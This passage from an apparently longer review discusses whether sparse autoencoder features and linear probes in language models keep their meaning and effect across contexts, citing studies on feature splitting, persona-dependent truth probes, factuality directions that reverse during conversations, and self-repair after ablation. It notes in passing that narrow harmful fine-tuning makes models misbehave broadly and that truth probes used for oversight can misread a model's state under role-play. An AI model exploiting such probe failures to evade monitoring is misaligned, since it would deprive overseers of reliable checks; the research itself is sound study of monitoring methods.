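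Some splits may not reflect a difference in meaning. Lubana and colleagues found that activations vary in more directions later in a text. The SAE's loss, however, adds up a separate penalty for each token, which amounts to assuming that about the same number of features is enough everywhere. They proved that an accurate SAE must sometimes use different sets of features for almost identical activations if it can use no more features at once than the number of directions in which the activations vary locally.

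Splitting also makes a dictionary less general. The dictionary with nine coloured shapes has no feature for "blue", so someone looking for blue things has to find three features and notice what they share. A blue pentagon might not activate any of them. A label that includes more context is less useful for predicting what will happen in a new context.

### Do larger dictionaries converge on one set of features?

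The case for large dictionaries would be stronger if splitting eventually stopped at a natural set of features. Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find such a "canonical" set, one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features each, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

They first inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some features improved the reconstruction because they added missing information, while others made it worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented. The larger SAE had 1,536 features, and 657 of them, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match among the smaller SAE's 768, so the smaller SAE was incomplete.

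To test whether the features of a large SAE could be broken down, a second SAE was trained on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. It represented each direction as a sum of about four components from a set of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with E. When a language model was given only descriptions of a feature's components, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the components accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions, so they leave out a lot of what distinguishes the large SAE's features.

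Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They studied only two models and no very large SAEs, so they can't rule out that dictionaries converge at some greater size.

There is some evidence that the number of features converges in a much simpler case. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. In a small network trained on three artificial tasks, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing if the penalty was weak. The count therefore depended on the SAE's settings even though the tasks limited how many meaningful features there could be, and nobody knows that limit for a language model.

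Retraining an SAE changes some of its features even when its size stays the same. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of having a close match in another SAE, but most features had a match either nearly always or almost never. Removing the stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

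The unstable features were rarer and often responded to fragments of words. Individually they didn't recur, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE. So there is a reproducible core, at least for SAEs of one size, and some of the apparent disagreement between runs is a different choice of axes for the same region.

Two SAEs with similar dictionaries can still activate different features on the same text. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that this can happen even with identical dictionaries. They also trained standard SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 40 active features per token. Their measure of overlap implies that two training runs agreed on roughly 23 of the 40. Allowing features to have negative activity raised this to about 31. A more powerful encoder almost eliminated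 disagreement on artificial data but didn't help on the language model. Nelson and colleagues call consistency between runs a "bare minimum" for uses such as oversight.

The choice of dictionary therefore partly determines whether a feature's meaning depends on context. Researchers could accurately describe the same model using a single "blue" feature that does different things for squares and circles, or using nine combined features that each behave consistently.

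### The strong feature hypothesis

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, questioned the idea behind ever larger dictionaries. Smith criticised the combination of two claims, that everything a network computes can be explained in terms of directions in its activation space, and that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of features would fully describe a model. The combination is close to Barlow's doctrine, with directions in place of neurons. Smith accepts the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions.

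One objection is that concepts have no obvious smallest size. A network might have a feature for dogs, for greyhounds or for both, and neither is clearly the simple concept. Smith compares a growing catalogue of features to a Borges story in which a man with a perfect memory gives every number its own name and can't see that this is the opposite of a number system.

Other objections concern what a catalogue would leave out. A direction might act like the counter in a computer program's loop, which has a clear role but doesn't stand for anything in the input or output. A network may also contain knowledge that it doesn't represent explicitly. The chess program AlphaZero can choose a move because of a long search through possible positions, without storing a reason for the choice anywhere.

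The objection closest to the findings from cortex is that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it, which may vary. While studying how small models process relative clauses, Smith found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. In the examples from the whole dataset that activated these features most, many of the features seemed to have a more specific role. The observation was informal, but it resembles what physiologists found when they tested cells with new stimuli.

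One commenter doubted that an experiment could distinguish between the hypothesis being false and it being true but with features people can't interpret. Smith replied that a structure would count against the hypothesis if it had a clear function but couldn't be broken down into separate directions, and cited research on features that need more than one dimension. For example, GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle.

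Another commenter argued that networks have a good reason to use directions, because when a network decides between two answers, the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them matters most. Smith considered this an empirical question and thought the best evidence for directions was that people had found many that worked reliably. The commenter's argument is also more about directions than about fixed meanings, because the boundary could lie elsewhere in another context.

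In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that it should have said the hypothesis *is* wrong. Smith emphasised that explaining a model's understanding of a concept by the activation of a feature leads to a regress, because one must then explain how the feature understands the concept. This is a good objection to using features to explain understanding, but a weaker one to the claim that a feature has a stable activation condition and downstream effect, because neither requires the feature to understand anything. Smith also thought the field had largely moved away from the strong hypothesis, and that SAEs were useful for exploring a model but not for finding its true variables.

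### What researchers recommend

Lubana and colleagues want interpretability researchers to follow neuroscientists who stopped assuming that the brain computes with independent units that each have one meaning. Their method resembles predictive coding in that it predicts part of each token's activations from those of earlier tokens and uses sparse features to describe what is new. On Gemma-2-2B, it reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs did.

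In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, groups of words based on the predictable part of their activations matched the correct grammar, while groups based on standard SAE features followed the misleading reading. The predictable part also tracked events in stories. However, it was studied mainly by comparing tokens with one another, so it doesn't provide a ready-made list of labels for context.

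*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) proposes using neuroscience methods to help check AI systems and interpretability methods to help study brains. Lad and colleagues' use of language models to describe neurons in V1 and V4 is an example of the second.

More detailed advice comes from Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They argue that neuroscientists made progress by dividing broad questions into narrower ones that need different evidence, and that interpretability researchers have been repeating some of the same mistakes. Applied to one of Smith's singular-or-plural features, their principles would lead to questions like these:

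- How much does the result depend on the SAE and the method of measurement?
- Is one feature the right unit, or does a group of features carry the information?
- Do later layers use the information, or is it merely present?
- What does the feature do, beyond making a difference when someone removes it?
- How does it work together with other parts of the model?
- What stays the same across different texts, training runs and models?

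Disabling part of a system can change the system's behavior without showing what role that part plays. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain area disrupts singing immediately, but permanent damage to it disrupts singing only temporarily. The immediate effect therefore reflects the disturbance to other areas as well as the loss of the area's own function. Disabling an attention head in a language model, one of the parts that bring in information from earlier tokens, also affects other parts. Later parts of the model can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. Disabling a head can therefore have different downstream effects in different contexts even if the head does the same job in each.

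Hu and colleagues support these principles with past cases but don't test whether following them produces better explanations. The last question is the most relevant to context, because it means treating a label based on one kind of text as a hypothesis about every other kind. Olah advised exploiting the advantages that neuroscientists lack, and testing labels on other kinds of text is a good way to do so. A physiologist can test a few hundred cells with a few dozen surrounds, while a computer can test every feature in a dictionary on millions of texts.

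## Do the features of a language model keep their meaning as the context changes?

Early work on BERT, an older language model from Google, showed that a neuron's label can depend on the kind of text used to choose it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the model's last layer, much as researchers now do to label SAE features. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about what particular songs mean. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels were about someone taking an object out of a pocket or a case. Each set suggests a clear label, but the three labels have nothing in common.

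Neuron 221 was not unusual, as neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets. Two readers both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions, which nobody would expect to stand for anything. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence for a label.

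Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each dataset fills its own region of activation space, so some cluster of similar sentences will lie furthest along any direction. Suppose that along one direction, a newspaper's football reports score 5 and its weather reports 2, while a cookbook's soup recipes score 3 and its bread recipes 1. Someone who reads the newspaper's top sentences will label the direction "football", and someone who reads the cookbook's will label it "soup", but neither label describes the direction.

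Some directions did keep their meaning across datasets. The team sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activity, then checked whether a given word became steadily more common or steadily less common from group to group. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any one dataset, but of only 1.9% in all four. Chance would produce about 1.7% in one dataset and almost none in all four, so a few of these relations are general, but most of those found in one dataset don't hold in all four.

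SAEs were meant to improve on units like these, so the result isn't direct evidence against SAE features. But they can have the same problem, like the feature that responded to islands in ordinary text and to nested indentation in code.

### Familiar words in new arrangements

A single prompt can also change how a model represents a word. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" at random on a square grid. They listed the words along a random path from neighbour to neighbour, and gave the list to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. To predict the next word, the model had to infer from the list which words were neighbours.

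They averaged each word's activations over its recent appearances and plotted the averages along the two directions in which these varied most. As the list got longer, the plotted points came to form the grid. In another test, which placed the words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but on opposite sides in layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

To measure the change, they added up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words:

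E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. E fell as the list grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. If the model had only copied pairs that had already appeared, its learning curve would have been different.

The days of the week gave a different result, because the model already represents them in a circle. Park and colleagues arranged the days in a scrambled order on a ring. The usual circle stayed in the two directions of greatest variation, and the scrambled ring appeared in the next two. With enough context, the model followed the scrambled order. A feature based on the first two directions would still have indicated the real weekday, so the prompt added a meaning without removing the old one. The same could be true of "apple", since a plot of two directions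 can't show whether the other directions still mark it as a fruit.

It is also unclear how much these new arrangements affect what the model does. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models often can't use them flexibly for other tasks. According to *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), a few worked examples can help, for instance when the task is to move two steps to the right on the grid.

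### A factuality direction that reverses

A list of words from a random walk is an unusual kind of text. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for similar changes in conversations, working mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

They began with yes/no questions on basic science and on the model itself, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They gave the model each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded its activations as it processed the answer. Then they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and an answer's score φ is higher the further its activations lie along that direction.

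To follow this direction through a conversation, they used a margin score:

margin = Σ_q [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)]

Suppose the probe scores "No" at 3 and "Yes" at −2 for the question about sound in space. The question then adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it adds −3. Raising the scores of all answers equally would leave the margin unchanged, so a negative margin means that the probe now scores the two kinds of answer in the opposite order.

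Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving it two examples of wrong answers was enough to reverse the first version of the direction. The margin became negative even for basic science questions. The probe might therefore have learned which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which answer was true. To separate the two, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on questions asked both with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to find a direction that worked in both cases.

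They then replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In the first, which came from earlier research, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the second, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The new probe's margin for basic facts stayed positive in both conversations. For questions about the topic of the conversation it became negative. The model's own answers changed in much the same way, as these shares of correct answers show:

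| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

For the consciousness questions, "correct" means denying that the model has experiences, which some people would dispute. The chakras questions are a clearer test.

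Several variations help to show what matters:

- When the team held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of replaying one, the results were similar.
- In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking.
- After the chakras conversation, they added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers. The margin moved part of the way back.
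- A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name had somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations.
- The 12B version of Gemma showed similar but weaker reversals. The 4B version changed little, perhaps because it keeps track of context less well.

The opposite-day result also appeared in Qwen3 14B, a model from another company. That model answered the consciousness questions at about chance level even without a conversation, so the team couldn't use it for the other tests.

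In a separate steering experiment, the team found a direction at the token just before the answer that predicted whether the answer would be "yes". Adding this direction to the activations made "yes" more likely when there was no conversation, but made "no" more likely after the chakras conversation. For the consciousness questions, its effect was about the same before and after the conversation. Because this direction came from a different token, the experiment doesn't show what the factuality direction does.

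Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few conversations and few concepts. They measured factuality after the answer was already in the text, so they can't say whether the model uses the factuality direction to choose an answer. Asking the question might change the role the model is playing. They also don't know how the change happens inside the model.

### Did the direction change its meaning?

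The probe's weights were the same throughout, so the reversal could mean that the direction stood for truth at first and for something else later, or that it always stood for something else, such as what the model's current role would assert. Ordinary question answering can't distinguish the two readings, because a helpful assistant asserts what is true.

The opposite-day control separates the true answer from what the model says, but not from what the model's role takes to be true. An assistant playing the game still knows the true answer and says the reverse, so a probe trained on the game can ignore what the model says and still rely on the role's beliefs. In the chakras conversation, by contrast, the role itself has different beliefs.

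Lampinen and colleagues think role-play explains their findings better than a change in what the model believes. The swings during the argument fit this explanation well, and so does the weak effect of stories, since a model that has written a story can return to the role of assistant when the user asks a question.

Other experiments give mixed support to this explanation. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements, without giving Llama 3.1 8B a persona. They then told the model to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. On controversial statements, the probes' outputs changed with the persona. For actions that conservatives tend to endorse, the median probability of being "acceptable" was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one, depending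 on the probe.

The instruction also changed how concepts related to one another. For 9,493 common words, the team measured where each lay between "liberal" and "conservative", and between "good" and "bad". Without a persona, the two measures were unrelated. Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (a correlation of 0.75), while under the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (0.79).

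Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much smaller changes. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin, and used a truth probe to score false claims that these people would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". If the probe tracked what the figure would assert, it should have scored these claims as true. The model took on the identities every time, but the claims scored close to other false ones. The role had some influence, though, because these claims scored slightly higher than false claims that the figure would have rejected. A direction that separated the two kinds of false claim was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction.

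The probe could detect larger changes. Training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make a model behave badly in many other ways. After such training, false claims that denied or praised historical atrocities moved 28% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. Training the model to play historical figures moved those figures' false beliefs only 5% of the way. Both kinds of training changed the model's weights, so neither shift is an effect of context.

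The two teams may disagree because they read the activations at different places. Kozlowski and colleagues used the last token before the model replies, where the activations probably reflect the coming answer. Sturgeon and colleagues used the end of the statement in the user's message. That can't be the whole explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they placed the statement in the model's own turn. The content of the statements may matter more, since political claims are contested today, while a model has been trained on a great deal of text that treats the aether as a mistake.

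A third description, between truth and role, is that probes may track whether a statement is true given the text so far. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), probes responded to earlier sentences that supported or contradicted a statement. Moving a premise's representation along the probe's direction also shifted the conclusion's position along it, which suggests that the model uses the direction in its reasoning. But earlier text that was irrelevant to the statement's truth often changed the scores too, so this description isn't accurate either.

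The second reading better explains the reversals during conversations. On this reading, the activation condition stays the same and the label was wrong, much as "an edge that belongs to something on the left" turned out to describe some V2 cells better than "an edge". But a revised label must also predict new cases, and "what the current role would assert" predicts the results on Darwin and the aether poorly. So there is good evidence that "true" is the wrong label for some of these directions, but no replacement yet fits all the results. On either reading, a method that interprets these directions without adjusting for the conversation will sometimes infer the opposite of the truth.

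### Direct tests of SAE features

Lampinen and colleagues tested probes and only inferred that the results are also a problem for SAEs. SAE features could plausibly do better, because an SAE learns from a wide range of text rather than a small set of examples chosen by researchers, and it might represent truth and role with separate features.

Kozlowski and colleagues tested this with one of their truth probes, which used only the activity of eight features from an existing SAE. Its accuracy on ordinary statements fell from 97% without a persona to 88% under the conservative persona, the only clear drop among their probes. For controversial factual claims that liberals tend to endorse, its median probability of "true" was 68% without a persona, 75% under the liberal persona and well below 50% under the conservative one. The persona therefore affects what we can infer from these eight features.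 The test doesn't show that any single feature had a wrong label, because the probe combined the eight with weights chosen to predict truth.

Much smaller changes in context can turn individual features off. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared phrases such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". They tested 200 nouns, adding up to five adjectives to each, and recorded which features were active on the noun. Although a yellow shovel is still a shovel, adding adjectives typically made 20% to 60% of the features active for the noun by itself inactive. The share rose with the number of adjectives.

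In the middle layers, roughly 60% of all lost features had been active in earlier layers, so the model may already have used their information by the time the SAE read the activations. About 80% of the lost features that had been active earlier had a value near zero before the SAE applied its threshold, and few had a strongly negative value, so most had faded rather than been suppressed.

Bolik and colleagues consider two explanations for the lost features and find neither sufficient. Interference between overlapping directions seems too weak. Feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one, also falls short, because SAEs designed to reduce it lost features at rates broadly similar to those of other SAEs. On artificial data with known features, wide enough SAEs kept the original features when a new one was added, so the losses aren't inevitable.

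Some of the losses may be harmless. In the short phrase, the noun comes directly after "a", and a feature that responds to this position should turn off when an adjective separates them. The team didn't sort lost features by whether their labels still applied, but automatic descriptions fitted the lost features slightly less well than the ones that stayed active. The results are therefore stronger evidence against treating a list of active features as a list of an object's properties than against any particular label.

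Paraphrases are a stricter test, because the meaning should stay the same while the words change. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) uses them to check SAEs that allow a fixed number of active features per token, so one feature can become active only if another turns off. The paper argues that a feature is unreliable, whatever its label, if it disappears when someone rewords a sentence.

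### Why SAEs treat tokens separately

SAE training gives a feature no particular reason to stay active throughout a passage. Lubana and colleagues show why. As in sparse coding, minimising the loss amounts to finding the most probable feature activities, given the model's activations and a prior. An SAE's loss adds up a separate sparsity penalty, λR(zₜ), for the list of activities zₜ at each token t. This corresponds to the prior

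P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ Πₜ exp(−λR(zₜ))

The prior is a product with one factor per token, so under it the features active at one token carry no information about those active at the next. The factors have the same form at every position in the text.

If a 100-token passage is in French, a "French" feature with an activity of 1 at every token adds 100λ to the loss, as much as 100 unrelated features that are each active once. Training can reduce the loss by leaving the feature off wherever it contributes little to the reconstruction. The label "French text" would then fit every passage in which the feature appears, even though the feature turned on and off within the passage for no obvious reason. Activations that clearly contain the feature can still outweigh the prior.

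Real activations don't match these assumptions because they are non-stationary, meaning that their statistics change with position. For example, the correlation between the activations at one token and those a fixed distance earlier depended on where in the text the pair was, unlike in an artificial signal with constant statistics. This is evidence against the prior, but not that features change their meaning. A perfectly reliable French feature would also be non-stationary if texts tended to switch to French halfway through.

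### Separating what is new from what context predicts

Temporal Feature Analysis, the alternative that Lubana and colleagues propose, works in three steps:

1. An attention layer compares the current token with earlier ones and combines information from the most relevant of them. The result is a list of feature activities, pₜ, which the dictionary D turns into the predictable part, Dpₜ.
2. The method subtracts this from the activations, and an ordinary SAE encoder describes the remainder, the novel part, with a few features, nₜ.
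3. With xₜ for the activations, training minimises ‖xₜ − D(pₜ + nₜ)‖² + λR(nₜ), so only the novel features incur a sparsity penalty.

For example, if the activations are (3, 1) and earlier tokens predict (3, 0), the novel part is (0, 1). The predictable part can now carry a lasting fact, such as "this text is in French", without penalty.

On web text, the predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's size but explained only 17% of the variance by itself, while the novel part explained 66%. Variance measures only departures from the average, so much of the predictable part seems to change little from token to token.

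The method reconstructs activations about as well as standard SAEs do, but it groups tokens differently:

| Text | Standard SAEs | Predictable part |
|---|---|---|
| 50 stories with clear events | Little similarity between tokens, even within an event | Tokens from the same event are similar |
| "The old man the boat" compared with "The sailors man the boat" | Similarity of subject and verb differs a lot between the sentences | Similarity is almost the same |
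| Random walks on a grid of words | The grid is partly visible | The grid is clearly visible |
| 1,000 conversations | The user's and assistant's words are mixed together | The two speakers are separate |

Some of this advantage is built in, because the predictable part combines information from earlier tokens, whereas a standard SAE processes one token at a time. The predictable part would therefore change slowly even if it had captured nothing about events. Smoothing alone is less likely to explain the grid, where neighbouring words in the list keep changing. To test whether the model used the grid, the team replaced the last token's predictable part with that of another word. The next-word predictions changed to match the grid for only four of the nine words, though no other code they tried allowed this kind of edit.

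The method also doesn't make the labels on individual features independent of context. The novel features are the ones researchers can label in the usual way, and they look much like ordinary SAE features, but they describe only what earlier text didn't predict. A novel "French" feature might be active when the text switches to French and inactive for the rest of the passage, much like an error neuron in predictive coding, so its label would have to be "unexpected French". Lubana and colleagues note that a single attention layer may miss some kinds of context, and that the method still treats the novel parts of different tokens as independent.

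A later design, described in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), gives each feature its own timescale, so some can persist longer than others. Features on the same topic tended to become active together and stay active while the topic continued. The activity of a feature's partners differed more between a continuing topic and a new one than the feature's own activity did. So even when features can persist, the topic of a text seems to be spread across groups of them, and the label of any one feature is an incomplete guide to it.

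## Does a feature have the same effect in every context?

A feature can turn on in exactly the situations its label describes and still change the output differently in each. This is a problem for anyone who steers a model by strengthening or removing a feature.

### Why a fixed direction has a variable effect

Removing an SAE feature always moves the activations in the same direction. If the SAE's reconstruction at one token is x̂, removing feature i leaves x̂ − fᵢdᵢ, where fᵢ is the feature's activity and dᵢ is its decoder direction. Training fixes dᵢ, so context can change only fᵢ, which sets the size of the step. But the rest of the model then processes the result, so the same step can have different effects depending on what else is in the activations.

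One reason is normalization. Llama and many other models rescale the activations before a layer reads them, using root-mean-square (RMS) normalization:

yⱼ = gⱼ xⱼ / √(ε + (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)/n)

Here xⱼ is one of the n activations at a token, gⱼ is a learned weight, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every activation at the token appears in the denominator, so removing one feature also rescales what all the others contribute. Suppose that n is 2, both weights are 1, and a feature has the direction (1, 0) and an activity of 3:

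| Rest of the activations | Normalized, with the feature | Normalized, without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | (0.85, 1.13) | (0, 1.41) | (−0.85, +0.28) |
| (0, −4) | (0.85, −1.13) | (0, −1.41) | (−0.85, −0.28) |
| (0, 40) | (0.11, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) | (−0.11, 0.00) |

In the first two rows, removing the feature has the same effect on the first number but opposite effects on the second, because whatever remains gets larger. In the third row, the other activations are so large that the feature has little effect.

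The third row resembles surround suppression, where activity in the pool reduces a cell's response. However, ε is so small that doubling every activation leaves the output the same, whereas the constant σ in the cortical equation makes responses grow with contrast when contrast is low. RMS normalization also divides all the activations at a token by the same number, which preserves their ratios, while cells in cortex can have different pools. Its pool covers only the current token, so earlier text affects the pool only through information that attention has already brought in.

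Later layers add more variation. Many artificial neurons pass on little or nothing when their input is negative. For example, a feature might add 2 to the input of a neuron that replaces negative values with zero. If the neuron's other inputs add up to −3, removing the feature doesn't change the output. If they add up to −1, removing it lowers the output by 1, and if they add up to 1, by 2. Attention can change the direction of the effect as well as its size. If a feature makes the next layer attend to an earlier word, the effect of removing the feature depends on what that word is.

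### Later layers that compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer partly compensated. They also found that some late layers lower the score of whichever token currently has the highest score.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the change in the correct next token's logit, the score from which the model computes that token's probability. If a head adds 0.5 to this score but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the model overcompensated and its prediction improved.

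Part of the repair came from normalization. If S is the number the model divides by before the replacement and S′ the number afterwards, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's own contribution

Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% difference in scaling restores almost 40% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalization may account for about 30% of the repair, and they doubted that a single explanation covers all of it.

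Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it mostly does. On their account, the later parts of the model don't react to the damage, because they were already opposing the signal before anyone removed it. They studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the correct answer. The team varied this main signal, λ, from its normal value (1) through a neutral value (0) to the value it would have for the opposite statement (−1). The contribution of a later component to the correct answer roughly followed a straight line:

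E(λ) = own + γλ

If "own" is −0.5 and γ is −1.5, the component normally contributes −2, and neutralizing the main signal raises this to −0.5. Someone who compared only these two values would conclude that the component had started compensating for the main signal, when its contribution had only become less negative.

Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the main signal, 52 by opposing it and 16 by reinforcing it. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the responses at two others fairly well. If a component had switched on only after damage, its response would have stayed flat and then risen. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than in the earlier study, but the two teams measured different things on different tasks. The components were neurons and other directions taken from the weights, not SAE features. Still,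 the result shows how fixed connections can make the effect of removing one part of a model depend on the activity of the other parts.

### Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to measure how much the effects of SAE features vary. They applied it to three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, that read Gemma-2-2B's activations after layer 12. Standard SAEs penalize activity, TopK SAEs keep only a fixed number of the most active features, and Matryoshka Batch TopK SAEs are a variant meant to learn features at several levels of detail.

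The team compared two groups of features. The first came from four tasks in which the prompt determines the answer: copying the word that followed a random sequence earlier, giving the label that the prompt had assigned to certain words, applying rules about invented categories ("every storpist is a stopin"), and translating words after a few examples. They kept the features that were active on at least 90% of the examples and in nearly all versions of the prompt. The second group concerned which country a city is in. A learned procedure chose which features to swap between prompts so that, for instance, the model would place Paris in Japan while its other facts about Paris stayed the same.

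For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active. They ran the rest of the model twice from the SAE's reconstruction, once with the feature and once without it. Both runs started from the reconstruction, so the SAE's own errors didn't affect the comparison. The difference between the runs is a list of changes in the scores of every token in the vocabulary. Rescaling each list to length 1 gives a direction vᵢ for context i, and the average similarity over all pairs of m contexts is

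C = (1 / m(m − 1)) Σᵢ≠ₖ vᵢ · vₖ

C is 1 if removing the feature always changes the output in the same direction and about 0 if the directions are unrelated. The team counted a feature as having one consistent direction only if C was at least 0.80. The changes in the first two rows of the normalization example have a similarity of exactly 0.80. For features below 0.80, the team looked for looser patterns, such as two opposite directions or a small set of shared ones.

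| | Copying, rules and translation (all SAEs) | Facts, standard SAE | Facts, TopK | Facts, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features with enough data | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| One consistent direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Some looser pattern | 3 | 1,090 | 435 | 533 |
| Diffuse or unresolved | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| No defined label | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |

One consistent direction was rare in every column, appearing in 0.1% to 1.2% of the fact features and 1.3% of the features for copying, rules and translation. The looser patterns were more common among the fact features (14% to 37%) than among the others (about 1%).

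The features without a defined label had enough data to test, but they met neither the criteria for a pattern nor those for "diffuse". They failed the test for one direction, so the figure of 3 in 239 still holds. But we can't say that their effects were diffuse, so Hoang and colleagues' finding that effects in the first group were overwhelmingly diffuse applies only to the 80 features that received a label. Another 8,750 fact features had too little usable data to test.

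The results also depend on which features were chosen. The count of 239 includes some features more than once because the tasks shared them, and 57 come from translation, which depends on knowledge of words as well as on the prompt. For the standard SAE, the procedure selected 12,900 features, about a fifth of the dictionary, for a single kind of fact, so many of them may have little to do with countries.

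The test is also stricter than some uses of a feature require. Suppose that removing a feature always lowers the score of "France" by 1 and also changes the scores of other words by an equal amount overall, in unrelated directions from one prompt to the next. C is then only 0.5, although the label "France" predicts the largest single change every time. Hoang and colleagues suggest something like this could happen with a real "France" feature, whose removal might favour "Japan" in one prompt and "Spanish" in another. Rescaling also gives tiny effects the same weight as large ones.

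### Why a copying feature should vary

A feature that copies words has to push the output in different directions for different words. It should raise the score of "apple" when the word to copy is "apple", and the score of "car" when the word is "car". These two effects are at right angles, so a feature that copied perfectly would have a C of about 0.

The function can therefore stay the same while the direction changes, as long as the label describes a relation, such as "raises the word that came next last time". Programmers similarly distinguish a value from a pointer, which gives the value's location. In Barack's example, the superior colliculus also has a stable role but a variable effect.

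A label like this still has to make testable predictions, or it would be compatible with any variation. For copying, the natural test is to remove the feature and check whether the score of the correct word falls in each new prompt. Hoang and colleagues ran a similar test on groups of features. When they removed nine TopK features selected for the word-label task, accuracy fell from 100% to 18%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 94% on average. In all 12 combinations of task and SAE, removing the selected features reduced accuracy more than removing the controls, although the smallest drop was only about 4 percentage points. The groups therefore contributed to these tasks across many prompts, but the experiment doesn't show that each feature in them had a stable function.

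### Reading a feature's effect from the weights

The labels discussed so far come mostly from the text that activates a feature. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead work out what a feature does from the weights of the SAE and the model. In simplified form, the direct effect of feature i on the score of token t is

dᵢ · uₜ

where uₜ is the list of weights that the model uses to compute that token's score. For one feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, the highest-scoring tokens included "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". A similar calculation with the encoder weights shows which input tokens should turn a feature on.

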